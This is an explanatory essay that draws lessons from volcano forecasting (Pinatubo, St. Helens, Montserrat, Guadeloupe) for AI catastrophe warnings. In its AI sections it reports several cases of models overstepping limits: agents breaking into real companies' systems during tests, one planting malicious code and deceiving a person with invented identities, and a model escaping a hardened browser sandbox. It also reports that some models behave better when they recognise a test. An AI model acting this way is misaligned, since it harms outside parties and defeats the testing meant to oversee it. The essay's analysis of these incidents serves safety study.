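# What volcanic crisis communication teaches about issuing AI catastrophe warnings

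## What volcano observatories and AI developers warn about

Volcanic crisis communication means telling people what a volcano may do before anyone knows whether it will. Fearnley, Winson and colleagues (2017) use the term broadly in *Volcano Crisis Communication* to include the instrument readings sent to scientists, the scientists' arguments about them, and the talks with officials and residents over what to do and when. Over about a century of this practice, some warnings have saved tens of thousands of lives, some have emptied towns for eruptions that never came, and some have prompted no one to leave.

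People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. They warn that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could help someone carry out a devastating attack or could escape human control. They too have to speak while the evidence is incomplete, and the disaster may never happen. Volcanologists have had much more practice at this, and their mistakes are better documented.

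### Magma, unrest and eruption

Magma is molten rock with gas dissolved in it. It collects in reservoirs some kilometres down and tends to rise because it is lighter than the rock around it. As it rises, it cracks that rock, causing swarms of small earthquakes, and makes the ground above swell by anything from a few millimetres to metres. The pressure on the magma also drops, so gas comes out of solution, as in an opened bottle of soda, and leaks from vents and soil. Volcanologists call activity above a volcano's normal background *unrest*, and their instruments detect it mostly as earthquakes, ground movement or gas.

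Much volcanic unrest ends without an eruption. Rising magma can stall because it loses its gas, cools and stiffens, or meets rock that it cannot break. In other cases no magma has risen at all, because hot water and gas moving through the rock under a volcano can shake and lift the ground by themselves. Forecasting is difficult because, from the surface, magma about to stall can look much like magma about to erupt.

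Eruptions can take several forms, which call for different precautions. In a magmatic eruption, new molten rock reaches the surface. In a phreatic explosion, heat turns underground water to steam, which blasts out old rock but no new magma. Phreatic explosions are usually small, but they can kill anyone near the crater. They often come with little warning because the pressure builds close to the surface and may leave few signs for instruments to record.

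A pyroclastic flow is a current of hot gas, ash and rock that runs downhill at several hundred degrees Celsius, often faster than a car on a motorway. People cannot outrun one, so the only protection is to leave beforehand. A pyroclastic flow from Mount Pelée destroyed Saint-Pierre in Martinique in 1902. A lahar is a mudflow of loose volcanic debris mixed with rain, lake water or melted snow. Lahars follow river valleys and can bury towns tens of kilometres away, where residents may feel safe from the volcano. Lahars from Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia did this in 1985, killing more than 23,000 people.

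Volcanologists grade the size of eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8, with each step above 2 about ten times larger than the one before. An eruption's size is a poor predictor of how many people it will kill. The Ruiz eruption was only a 3, but it melted part of the summit ice above inhabited valleys.

### What an observatory does

A volcano observatory is a scientific body that monitors a volcano and advises the authorities and the public. According to Fearnley and colleagues, the earliest opened at Asama in Japan and in Hawaii at the start of the twentieth century. Staff do much of their work while volcanoes are quiet. They reconstruct past eruptions, map the areas that flows and lahars could reach, and decide which volcanoes to monitor with instruments. In the United States, a national scheme ranked 169 volcanoes using 15 factors for the hazard and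 9 for what is exposed to it, including aircraft.

Such rankings are limited by what people know about each volcano. A worldwide list of dangerous volcanoes drawn up for UNESCO in 1984 missed the potential of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, for a large explosive eruption. Less than a decade later, Pinatubo produced one of the largest eruptions of the century. Fearnley and colleagues do not treat this as carelessness, because the list reflected what was known at the time. The example is still a useful caution against taking the absence of a warning as evidence of safety.

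Once unrest begins, the observatory mainly advises the civil-protection officials who can close roads and order evacuations. *Scientific communication of uncertainty during volcanic emergencies* describes the task at this stage as turning the science into clearly explained scenarios that those officials can use. Airlines also need advice. Ash from Galunggung in Java and Redoubt in Alaska nearly brought down two airliners, and those incidents helped lead to the colour codes now used to warn aviation how dangerous a volcano is. Residents and journalists also question the scientists directly, regardless of official channels.

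Observatory scientists rarely have the authority to order an evacuation. One reason, according to Fearnley and colleagues, is that volcanologists do not usually know the economic, cultural and political circumstances relevant to that decision.

### The false alarm and the missed event

Anyone responsible for warnings can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning or protective action that is not followed by a disaster. On Guadeloupe in 1976, steam explosions led to a mass evacuation, but no magmatic eruption followed. A missed event is a disaster that happens without adequate warning. The 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico killed about 2,000 people. Fearnley and colleagues attribute the deaths to a lack of monitoring and background knowledge about the volcano, and to mixed messages from scientists to the military officers managing the emergency.

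Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed eruptions, and vice versa. Suppose an observatory sees 100 episodes of unrest, 20 of which will end in eruption. If its staff warn whenever the signs are moderately strong, they might catch 18 eruptions but also raise 40 false alarms. If they wait for very strong signs, they might raise only 10 false alarms but catch only 12 eruptions. No rule can eliminate both errors as long as some harmless episodes look like dangerous ones. Better evidence can reduce both, which is a large part of the case for buying more instruments.

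When eruptions are rarer, a larger share of warnings are false. The looser rule has a 90% chance of catching an eruption and a 50% chance of a false alarm in a harmless episode. If the staff keep that rule and only 2 of the 100 episodes end in eruption, they will issue about 51 warnings, and about 49 will be false, even though their skill hasn't changed. Forecasters of very rare disasters should therefore expect most of their warnings to be false, and this applies with some force to catastrophes that have never happened.

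The warner's own interests can also affect the decision to warn. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large risks. Participants expected that if nothing happened, others would call them alarmist and blame them for the waste. This pressure makes it more likely that a real event will come without a warning.

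### AI catastrophe warnings at the end of 2026

An AI catastrophe warning, as used here, is a public statement that AI could cause, or help someone to cause, harm that is widespread and hard to reverse. Most such warnings concern either misuse, in which people use a model to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, or loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as models departing from their authorised limits so far that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. The institute expects this to happen gradually, without a single dramatic event.

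The most formal warnings come from the developers. Several have published safety frameworks, which define levels of dangerous ability (capability thresholds) and commit the company to a response at each. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used its framework to warn about Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model meets that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

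Volcanologists are familiar with phrases like "cannot rule out", which mean that the signs are compatible with a dangerous state but don't confirm it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed 25 days later, on 1 September, that the model had reached the threshold. The company's experts had watched it break out of a hardened web browser's defences and run commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI warned that malicious people could use the model to do harm, or that the model could take damaging actions nobody had authorised, but judged its safeguards good enough for release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that by 17 November the company had launched two successors at the Critical level, one of which was also rated "High" for its ability to improve AI systems. OpenAI builds and sells the models it issues warnings about, a conflict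 of interest that no volcano observatory has.

Government institutes also test frontier models, and some of that work reaches the public through the companies whose models they tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), a safety document, has sections on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and of how well people can monitor it.

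Other warnings come from incidents. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by the official who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, describes two from that summer. In one, an Anthropic agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used invented identities to trick a person into running it. In the other, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. They took more than 17,000 actions on their own before Hugging Face contained them, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. The former official worries that people will dismiss such cases because nobody was hurt. Whether future incidents come to light also depends partly on the country where they happen. The World Internet Conference's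 *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

Scientists warn through collective reports, surveys and open statements, which do not all agree. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). For that, AI would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also reported recent cases of agents acting maliciously by themselves, which at least suggests that some of these abilities deserve watching. In June 2026 researchers from Queensland and MIT published a survey of 272 AI experts,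 which the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) summarised as finding a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology.

Open statements are much shorter and starker. In the best known, from May 2023, hundreds of technology leaders signed a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI (Michigan Public, *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, 2023). Individuals have since gone further. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told *WIRED* that AI's own builders think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, a response to that interview, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) objects less to the warning than to how people repeat it, dropping "could" and keeping the date. He argues that a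 forecast needs a clearly defined event, and that evidence for a major cyberattack does not establish the probability of human extinction, which is a different event.

His point marks a difference between AI warnings and volcanic ones. An observatory can usually name the mountain, the valleys at risk, and the kind of flow that would reach them. The open statements about AI name an outcome but are vague about how it would happen. OpenAI's announcement in August described an ability precisely, but not the harm that might eventually follow.

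People interpret the same probability differently, so a number does not settle what a warning means. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), AI researchers may use a 10% "p(doom)", their slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside the laboratories compare the figure with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug, and take it as a safety alarm.

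Politicians seldom have their own evidence, so their statements rely on other people's. Some have asked for a warning system before there is a specific warning to issue. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The former head of CISA has proposed that the United States set up a weekly council of AI companies and security officials, which would send its assessment to one senior person in the White House with the power to act on it. That would give AI warnings a designated recipient, which volcanic warnings in many countries already have.

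### Who has linked the two fields

Lara Mani, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), is the clearest personal link between the two fields. The University of Cambridge's profile *Dr Lara Mani* gives her background as volcanic risk studies and her current work as studying which messages and methods make people take global catastrophic risks seriously. She has used role-playing games to raise awareness of AI safety, according to *Lara Mani*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. She has also discussed AI and volcanic eruptions together in a podcast interview about communicating such threats, which CSER has publicised.

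In *Lessons from 40 years of communicating volcanic risk during crises*, Mani, Barclay, Fearnley and colleagues (2025) look back over the period since Nevado del Ruiz. They judge that risk communication has become central to managing volcanic crises and that effective tools exist, but that considerable challenges remain. The piece is a four-page comment in *Nature Geoscience*, so it reflects the judgement of experienced people more than a systematic review of evidence.

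Nobody appears to have published a study comparing volcanic warning practice with warnings about AI. Writers on AI have used other fields as models. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure to argue that AI companies have focused on prevention and neglected the capacity to respond together when prevention fails. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, look to nuclear energy and aviation. The Jakarta Post's *Lessons from volcano warnings in predicting the next pandemic* (2022) applies volcanic experience to disease, and its main lesson is that good science communication has often led to no action. Any claim that a particular volcanic practice would work for AI is therefore an inference from one field's record that has not yet been tested directly.

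## Turning ambiguous signs into a probability

Scientists can't see inside a restless volcano, so they infer what is happening from signs that reach the surface. They list the processes that might be causing the unrest, work out how each would affect their instrument readings, and look for a measurement that would distinguish between them. This reasoning is unusually easy to follow in the 1991 crisis at Mount Pinatubo because the scientists later published what they had believed at each stage, including what they got wrong.

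### Three explanations for the unrest at Pinatubo

Pinatubo, on the Philippine island of Luzon, had been quiet for about 500 years and had no monitoring instruments. On 2 April 1991, steam explosions opened a line of vents high on its north side. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) installed seismographs within days and found 40 to 200 small earthquakes a day. A team from the US Geological Survey (USGS) arrived later that month. Without earlier readings, nobody could tell how unusual the earthquakes were. The Aeta, the indigenous people living on the mountain, told the scientists that nothing like this activity had happened in their memory or oral tradition, which was the nearest thing to a baseline.

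Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*, set out the three explanations that the joint team considered. Each predicted something different.

| Explanation | Expected earthquakes | Expected sulphur dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Tectonic: ordinary faults are slipping | Possibly all away from the volcano | Little or none |
| Hydrothermal: hot groundwater is boiling and moving | All shallow | Very little, because the sulphur would mostly come out as hydrogen sulphide |
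| Magmatic: molten rock is rising | Small, at various depths beneath the volcano | Any amount, including none at an early stage |

The magmatic explanation makes the vaguest predictions. Groundwater can absorb sulphur dioxide for months, so magma may be rising while instruments detect no gas. A lot of gas would be strong evidence for magma, but finding none would be only weak evidence against it.

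By 7 May the team could locate the earthquakes, which fell into two groups. One was 4 to 6 km down, about 5 km north-west of the summit, which was too deep for the hydrothermal explanation but fitted the tectonic one. The other was shallow, under the north flank, and fitted all three explanations. At least three-quarters of the earthquakes belonged to the north-western group, which lay beneath geologically young faults, according to Harlow, Power and colleagues in *Precursory Seismicity and Forecasting of the June 15, 1991, Eruption*. An earlier study of 35 destructive shallow earthquakes along Central America's volcanic chain had tied only two to eruptions. On the earthquakes alone, the harmless tectonic explanation was reasonable.

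The team flew a spectrometer under the volcano's plume to measure how much ultraviolet sunlight the sulphur dioxide absorbed, then used the plume's width and speed to calculate tonnes per day. The first flight, on 13 May, was in a US Air Force helicopter whose rotor interfered badly with the signal, but it still measured about 500 tonnes a day. Based on the gas measurements, the team ruled out the tectonic explanation and, more tentatively, the hydrothermal one.

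In *Monitoring Sulfur Dioxide Emission at Mount Pinatubo*, Daag, Tubianosa and colleagues list later readings of 1,800 tonnes on 21 May, 1,160 on 24 May and 5,020 on 28 May. Each figure was rough, because in light winds an error in the wind speed could throw it off by 50 to 100%. But such errors couldn't explain a tenfold rise over two weeks, and the team concluded that magma was rising. After the eruption, the scientists realized that the increase might instead have come from heat boiling off the groundwater that absorbed the gas. That would also have been a bad sign, because something had to be supplying the heat.

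On 19 May a colleague overseas, who had analysed some of the early earthquake records, faxed the team his opinion that the swarm looked tectonic and was "not very dangerous". This was a reasonable reading of the one data set he had, but the team set it aside because of the gas. Punongbayan and colleagues think the fax could have been disastrous without the other data, since people in the Philippines often defer to foreign experts.

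The team knew that magma was involved but not whether it would erupt. Other volcanoes, including Etna and Nevado del Ruiz, had reached gas outputs of 5,000 tonnes a day without a large explosive eruption following. Widespread earthquakes had continued for years at Long Valley in California and the Phlegraean Fields in Italy without an eruption. Harlow and colleagues report that until the end of May they put the chance of an eruption at "very roughly" 50%.

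The scientists used different evidence to estimate the likely size of an eruption. Radiocarbon dating of charcoal from old pyroclastic-flow deposits suggested that Pinatubo erupted every 500 to 1,000 years, and every past eruption they could identify had been big. They therefore told officials in May that they did not know whether or when the volcano would erupt, but that an eruption would almost certainly be serious. They still underestimated the worst case. Newhall (2021), a member of the team, reports in *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn’t* that fieldwork after the 1991 eruption revealed prehistoric ones several times larger. The team had missed their full size because younger sediment covered the far edges of their deposits.

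### Why less gas meant more danger

The sulphur dioxide reading fell to 1,760 tonnes two days after its 28 May peak and to 260 by 5 June, about half the figure that had first indicated magma. The obvious inference was that the magma had stalled or had lost most of its gas, and magma without much gas cannot explode violently. Newhall recalls that the well-known volcanologist Haroun Tazieff made a similar inference at Mount St. Helens, in the US state of Washington, on 6 April 1980. He took very low sulphur dioxide as a sign that no serious eruption was coming, six weeks before the catastrophic eruption of 18 May.

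The Pinatubo team were puzzled, but they settled on a different explanation. Magma near the surface cools and stiffens, and it can form a crust or squeeze shut the cracks that let gas escape. The gas then stays in the magma and the pressure rises. If so, the same drop in gas meant the volcano was becoming more dangerous.

Earthquakes helped to separate the two readings. They should have eased if the magma had stalled, but they became more frequent in the first week of June and came to outline a narrow column from 5 km down to the surface. On 7 June a lava dome began to grow and gas escaped again, and on 10 June gas output exceeded the instrument's range at more than 13,000 tonnes. The first big explosion followed on 12 June and the climactic eruption on 15 June, by which time the authorities had moved tens of thousands of people. *FIRE and MUD*, the collected scientific account of the eruption,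 adds that observers have since seen the same sudden drop in gas output at Galeras in Colombia and Colima in Mexico. Newhall now regards such a drop as a warning sign.

The team got this right without some of the evidence. In *Precursory Deep Long-Period Earthquakes at Mount Pinatubo*, White counts about 600 deep earthquakes of an unusual low-frequency type in late May and early June, more than researchers had previously reported from all volcanoes in comparable settings combined. Harlow and colleagues say they failed to recognise the Pinatubo earthquakes at the time because their software was limited and they had little time for analysis. After the dome appeared, the mountain went quiet for about 30 hours, and some of the scientists thought they had overreacted.

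### Multiplying along an event tree

An event tree is a branching diagram that turns this kind of reasoning into a number. It starts from what is happening now and leads through increasingly specific events to the outcome people care about. Each branch carries a conditional probability, the chance of that event if everything before it on the path has happened. Multiplying these probabilities along the path gives the probability of the outcome. Scientists at Mount St. Helens were the first to use event trees in volcanology, during the eruptions of 1980 to 1986, according to Wright, Driedger and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a volcanic risk management system at Mount St. Helens*.

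Where records exist, some of the probabilities can be calculated by counting past events. Suppose a volcano has erupted 8 times in 400 years, giving it a long-run chance of erupting of 2% a year. If magma has caused unrest there 16 times, and 8 of those episodes ended in eruptions, new unrest of that kind raises the probability of an eruption from 2% to 50%. If there had been 40 episodes instead of 16, the probability would be only 20%. In practice, at large volcanoes with sticky, silica-rich magma, only one or two episodes of unrest in ten lead to a magmatic eruption, whereas at Kīlauea in Hawaii more than half of magma intrusions do.

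The table follows one path to estimate how likely a VEI 3 eruption is to kill a resident of a hypothetical town with a pyroclastic flow. The town is 10 km north of a volcano that has just become restless.

| Event | Probability, if all the events above happen | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Magma is causing the unrest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The magma erupts | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The eruption is a VEI 3 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
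| It produces a pyroclastic flow | 0.9 | 0.034 |
| The flow heads north | 0.3 | 0.010 |
| It travels at least 10 km | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| The resident is still in town | 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| The flow kills the resident | 0.95 | 0.00096 |

The answer is about 1 in 1,000, similar to the yearly risk of death in a dangerous job such as logging. Larger eruptions need a separate path. Suppose an eruption of VEI 4 or more has a probability of only 0.05, but its flows have a 0.8 chance of heading north and a 0.7 chance of reaching the town. With the other figures unchanged, the risk from that path is about 3 in 1,000. The larger eruption is a third as likely as the VEI 3 but adds three times as much to the resident's risk, so an analysis that covered only the most likely kind of eruption would miss most of the danger.

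The tree also shows that an evacuation lowers the chance that the resident is still in town but does not change the volcano's behaviour.

Small errors multiply, however. If each of the eight estimates in the table were 30% too high, the final figure would be about eight times too high. Volcanologists have shifted the result by more than a factor of ten by deliberately pushing every estimate in one direction.

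On 17 May 1991 the Pinatubo team showed a tree of this kind to the head of the Philippine civil defence office and to the commanders of Clark Air Base, a large American base near the volcano. Punongbayan and colleagues credit the tree with setting out every outcome, giving rough relative likelihoods and showing the main uncertainties. They also admit that the figures were subjective estimates and "implied that we understood the situation better than we really did". They do not know whether or how the officials used the tree.

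If scientists withhold an uncertain estimate, decision-makers may rely on a worse one of their own. At Mount St. Helens, geologists were reluctant to give figures they could not defend statistically. Officials and loggers told them that they were used to deciding under high uncertainty, and that any geologist's estimate would be better than their own.

### Weighting the experts on Montserrat

Many branches of an event tree have no counts from which to calculate a probability, so experts have to estimate it. Experts disagree, and the most senior or confident person in the room can easily end up setting the figure. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine their estimates. Its best-known use in volcanology is on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, home to about 12,000 people before the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall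 and Wadge, 2015) describes a consistent, quantitative assessment of the risk that ran from 1997 to 2014, through years of highly variable activity.

Aspinall (2006) explains in *Structured elicitation of expert judgement for probabilistic hazard and risk assessment* that the procedure weights experts by performance and relies on proper scoring rules. Under these rules, experts score best, on average, by stating what they really believe. The procedure came from the "classical model" of the risk analyst Roger Cooke, as Brown and Aspinall note in a paper on the safety of dams.

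In the classical model, experts first answer test questions whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one with a 5% chance that the true answer lies below it, a middle one with an even chance either way, and a high one with a 5% chance that the true answer lies above it. The organisers then compare these values with the true answers. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value.

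If expert A's answers fall exactly like that, A's calibration score is 1. If five of expert B's answers fall into each of the four zones, B's ranges missed the truth ten times in 20 questions, when they should have missed it about twice. B's calibration score is the probability, from a statistical test, that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That is about 0.00014, or one in 7,000. The organisers multiply each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. B's calibration score is so much lower than A's that narrow ranges cannot make up the difference. In the usual version, the organisers give no weight to experts below a cut-off.

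They then ask the questions that matter and average the answers using the weights. If an expert with three-quarters of the weight puts the chance of a dome collapse at 10%, and another with one-quarter puts it at 50%, the group's estimate is 20%. The experts agree to the method beforehand, but nobody has to change their mind, and their reputations don't affect the weights.

The result then depends on whether people who judge the limits of their own knowledge well on the test questions also do so on the real ones. Conditions on Montserrat were fairly favourable for that assumption, because the experts faced similar questions about the same volcano for years and could see how their earlier judgements had turned out.

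### Forecasting with and without repetition

Forecasters got even more practice at Mount St. Helens, where a lava dome grew in pulses, with occasional explosions, after the May 1980 eruption until October 1986. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) reports accurate warnings for 19 of 21 explosions, some up to three weeks ahead. An older USGS page on its warning scheme gives 17 of 21 eruptions, while another USGS account says scientists reliably forecast every dome-building episode except one small event. The sources do not all count the same thing, but even the lowest figure is above 80%.

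*Predicting eruptions at Mount St. Helens, June 1980 through December 1982* (Swanson, Casadevall and colleagues, 1983) reports that forecasters predicted thirteen eruptions in that period. At first their predictions usually came a few hours ahead or less, but from April 1981 they came between three days and three weeks ahead. By then the forecasters had learned how the crater floor and the dome deformed before each eruption, and could check new measurements against that pattern.

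Forecasters at Mount St. Helens also learned to recognise departures from the volcano's usual pattern. The advisory of 12 March 1982, preserved in *Mount St. Helens Volcano Updates* (1982), used the rate of ground deformation to forecast an eruption within three weeks. It added that the earthquakes differed from those before the 1980 and 1981 eruptions, which raised the possibility of something more hazardous. An explosive eruption followed on 19 March and set off a lahar.

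Scientists could not predict all of the volcano's activity this well. Before the end of 1984 they failed to predict two dome-building episodes, both of which followed explosions that had blown away a substantial part of the dome. Swanson, Casadevall and colleagues (1985) explain in *Forecasts and predictions of eruptive activity at Mount St. Helens, USA* that losing this rock reduced the pressure holding the magma down, so the usual signs never developed. Wright and colleagues report six explosions between 1989 and 1991 that came without warning, and they found no short-term precursors to the great eruption of 18 May 1980.

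At Pinatubo there was no such series to learn from. Newhall notes that no VEI 6 eruption had occurred anywhere in the era of modern monitoring. The team knew something about the signs before VEI 4 and 5 eruptions, but not whether a larger eruption would simply show stronger versions of them. They relied on physical reasoning, comparisons with other volcanoes and the old deposits. This worked, but one success can't establish how often the approach would work. One eruption also can't show whether a 50% forecast was right, whereas 21 episodes at one volcano are enough to show whether the forecasters have any skill.

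### What an AI evaluation measures

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a seismic network is the capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or the wrong instructions. Magma and gas readings have the same asymmetry. OpenAI's warnings about Astra followed this pattern, as the company could not rule out the "Critical" level in August and confirmed it in September.

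A model's ability leads to disaster only if other things also happen. An event tree for misuse might have five branches: the model has the ability, someone tries to use it for harm, the developer's safeguards fail, the target's defences fail, and the damage spreads widely. Capability evaluations mostly inform the first branch. Tests of safeguards give some evidence about the third, although real attackers may be more patient or inventive than testers.

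Volcanologists can estimate the probabilities of many later branches of an event tree by counting past eruptions. Of 62 eruptions of VEI 4 or more in one twentieth-century data set, about 70% produced pyroclastic flows, and researchers have measured how far such flows travel. Nobody has comparable counts for AI catastrophes, and there is no record of earlier ones to study. Suppose two analysts accept the same evaluation and agree that an AI system has the ability it tested. One gives each of the four remaining steps to catastrophe a probability of 0.5, and the other gives each 0.1. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe are about 6% and 0.01%, a 625-fold difference even though they agree about the test result.

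It is also hard to learn from experience how well evaluations predict harm. A record like the one for St. Helens would need many cases in which testers reported a dangerous ability and people later saw whether harm followed. But a worrying result leads the developer to add safeguards. If no harm follows, the outcome alone does not show whether the safeguards worked or the danger was small.

AI testers have a large advantage over volcanologists because they can run the same model through the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. They can therefore quickly learn a great deal about how models behave in tests, though the results may not carry over to behaviour outside them.

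### How far apart the AI experts are

Estimates of the overall probability of catastrophe differ widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-term predictions. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The gap remained after participants had spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones.

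In a smaller follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people because they disagreed. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. These figures predate the current models, and opinions may have moved since.

Part of the disagreement is about what kind of thing AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered around two views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The University of Queensland's 2026 survey also found serious concern. Experts can agree that a risk is serious and still give probabilities that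 differ a hundredfold. Decision researchers use the term deep uncertainty for cases where experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities.

Cooke's method would produce a single number from such a group, but probably not a more trustworthy one. Test questions about AI are easy to write, for example about future benchmark scores or the number of reported incidents, but the people who answer them well may not be the ones who are right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%, but AI achieved it that year. Overall, the institute found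 the two groups about equally accurate and saw no clear link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so weights based on those questions would not have favoured either side.

A pooled figure could also mislead. Averaging 20% and 0.12% with equal weights gives about 10%, which is close to neither group's view. A reader couldn't tell it from a 10% that everyone agreed on.

Elicitation would be more useful if it asked experts about one branch of the event tree at a time. Experts who differ a hundredfold on the final figure may agree that a model has an ability but disagree about whether safeguards will hold or whether a failure would spread. Some of these narrower questions can have answers within a year or two, and organisers could score the experts on them. I expect this would show where their disagreement comes from well before it resolved it.

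### The 2026 test incidents as unrest

In 2026, several AI models got into real computer systems outside the tests they were undergoing. These incidents are the closest thing AI has had to volcanic unrest because they were clearly abnormal, apparently short of disaster, and open to more than one explanation. The models came from several developers, including Meta (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026) and Google (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

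At least three explanations are possible, and as at Pinatubo, each predicts different evidence. The models may have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, in which case clear information that a target is real should stop them. They may have been reckless, pursuing the task despite signs that the target was real, but without hiding anything from the people running the test. Or they may have had a hidden aim of their own, which would predict concealment and actions that did not serve the task.

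Anthropic examined four incidents involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. These facts partly support an innocent explanation, but Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

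The incident in which an Anthropic agent used invented identities occurred in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This is strong evidence that the model was not simply confused, at least in that situation. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

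The findings fit recklessness best. The UK case adds a willingness to deceive outsiders to finish a task, and neither organisation's published conclusions establish a hidden aim. The institute's replay is the AI counterpart of the gas flight of 13 May 1991, a measurement chosen because the competing explanations predicted different results. The replay has the same limit as the first gas reading, which showed the Pinatubo team what kind of process was under way but not whether it would end in an eruption. A handful of known incidents also can't give a rate unless someone counts the tests in which nothing went wrong.

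The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often stated that they were being tested. Fewer attacks could mean that the models are safer, or that they behave better when they recognise a test. At Pinatubo, the earthquakes kept the team from taking the fall in gas emissions as good news. AI testers likewise need a second measurement that does not depend on whether the model has recognised the test.

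## Deciding when an uncertain forecast justifies costly action

Officials who are told there is a 10% chance of an eruption still have to decide whether that justifies evacuating a town. In 1976 the authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe had no agreed probability and no rule for using one. They evacuated about 70,000 people, and the eruption they feared did not happen.

### Guadeloupe, 1975–77

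La Soufrière is a volcano above Basse-Terre, the capital of Guadeloupe, which is part of France. Its observatory had recorded about 15 small earthquakes a month for two decades, but the number began to climb in July 1975. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) counts 296 earthquakes in a swarm that November and December, and 2,713 between March and early July 1976, when the monthly rate was about 45 times normal.

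In November 1975 Feuillard, who ran the observatory, told the prefect (the French state's representative on the island) that an eruption might follow, and the prefect asked for an emergency plan. They had little evidence to go on, because the monitoring network was rudimentary and scientists knew little about the volcano's past. But people remembered the destruction of Saint-Pierre, on nearby Martinique, in 1902. *The review of the 1975-1977 eruption of La Soufrière de Guadeloupe (FWI)* (Beauducel and Besson, 2008) reports that the French president demanded "zero fatality".

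On 8 July 1976 the volcano exploded. SEAN's *Soufrière Guadeloupe 1976 eruption* (1976), a set of Smithsonian Institution bulletins, describes 40 minutes of darkness under the ash. About 25,000 people fled without being ordered to. Two days later the prefect asked people to resume normal life, and nearly everyone was back within two weeks. Haroun Tazieff, who headed the volcano observatories of the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP), flew in and told the prefect that no magma was rising. He then left for Ecuador and suggested that the prefect call Tomblin, a scientist based in Trinidad, if activity increased.

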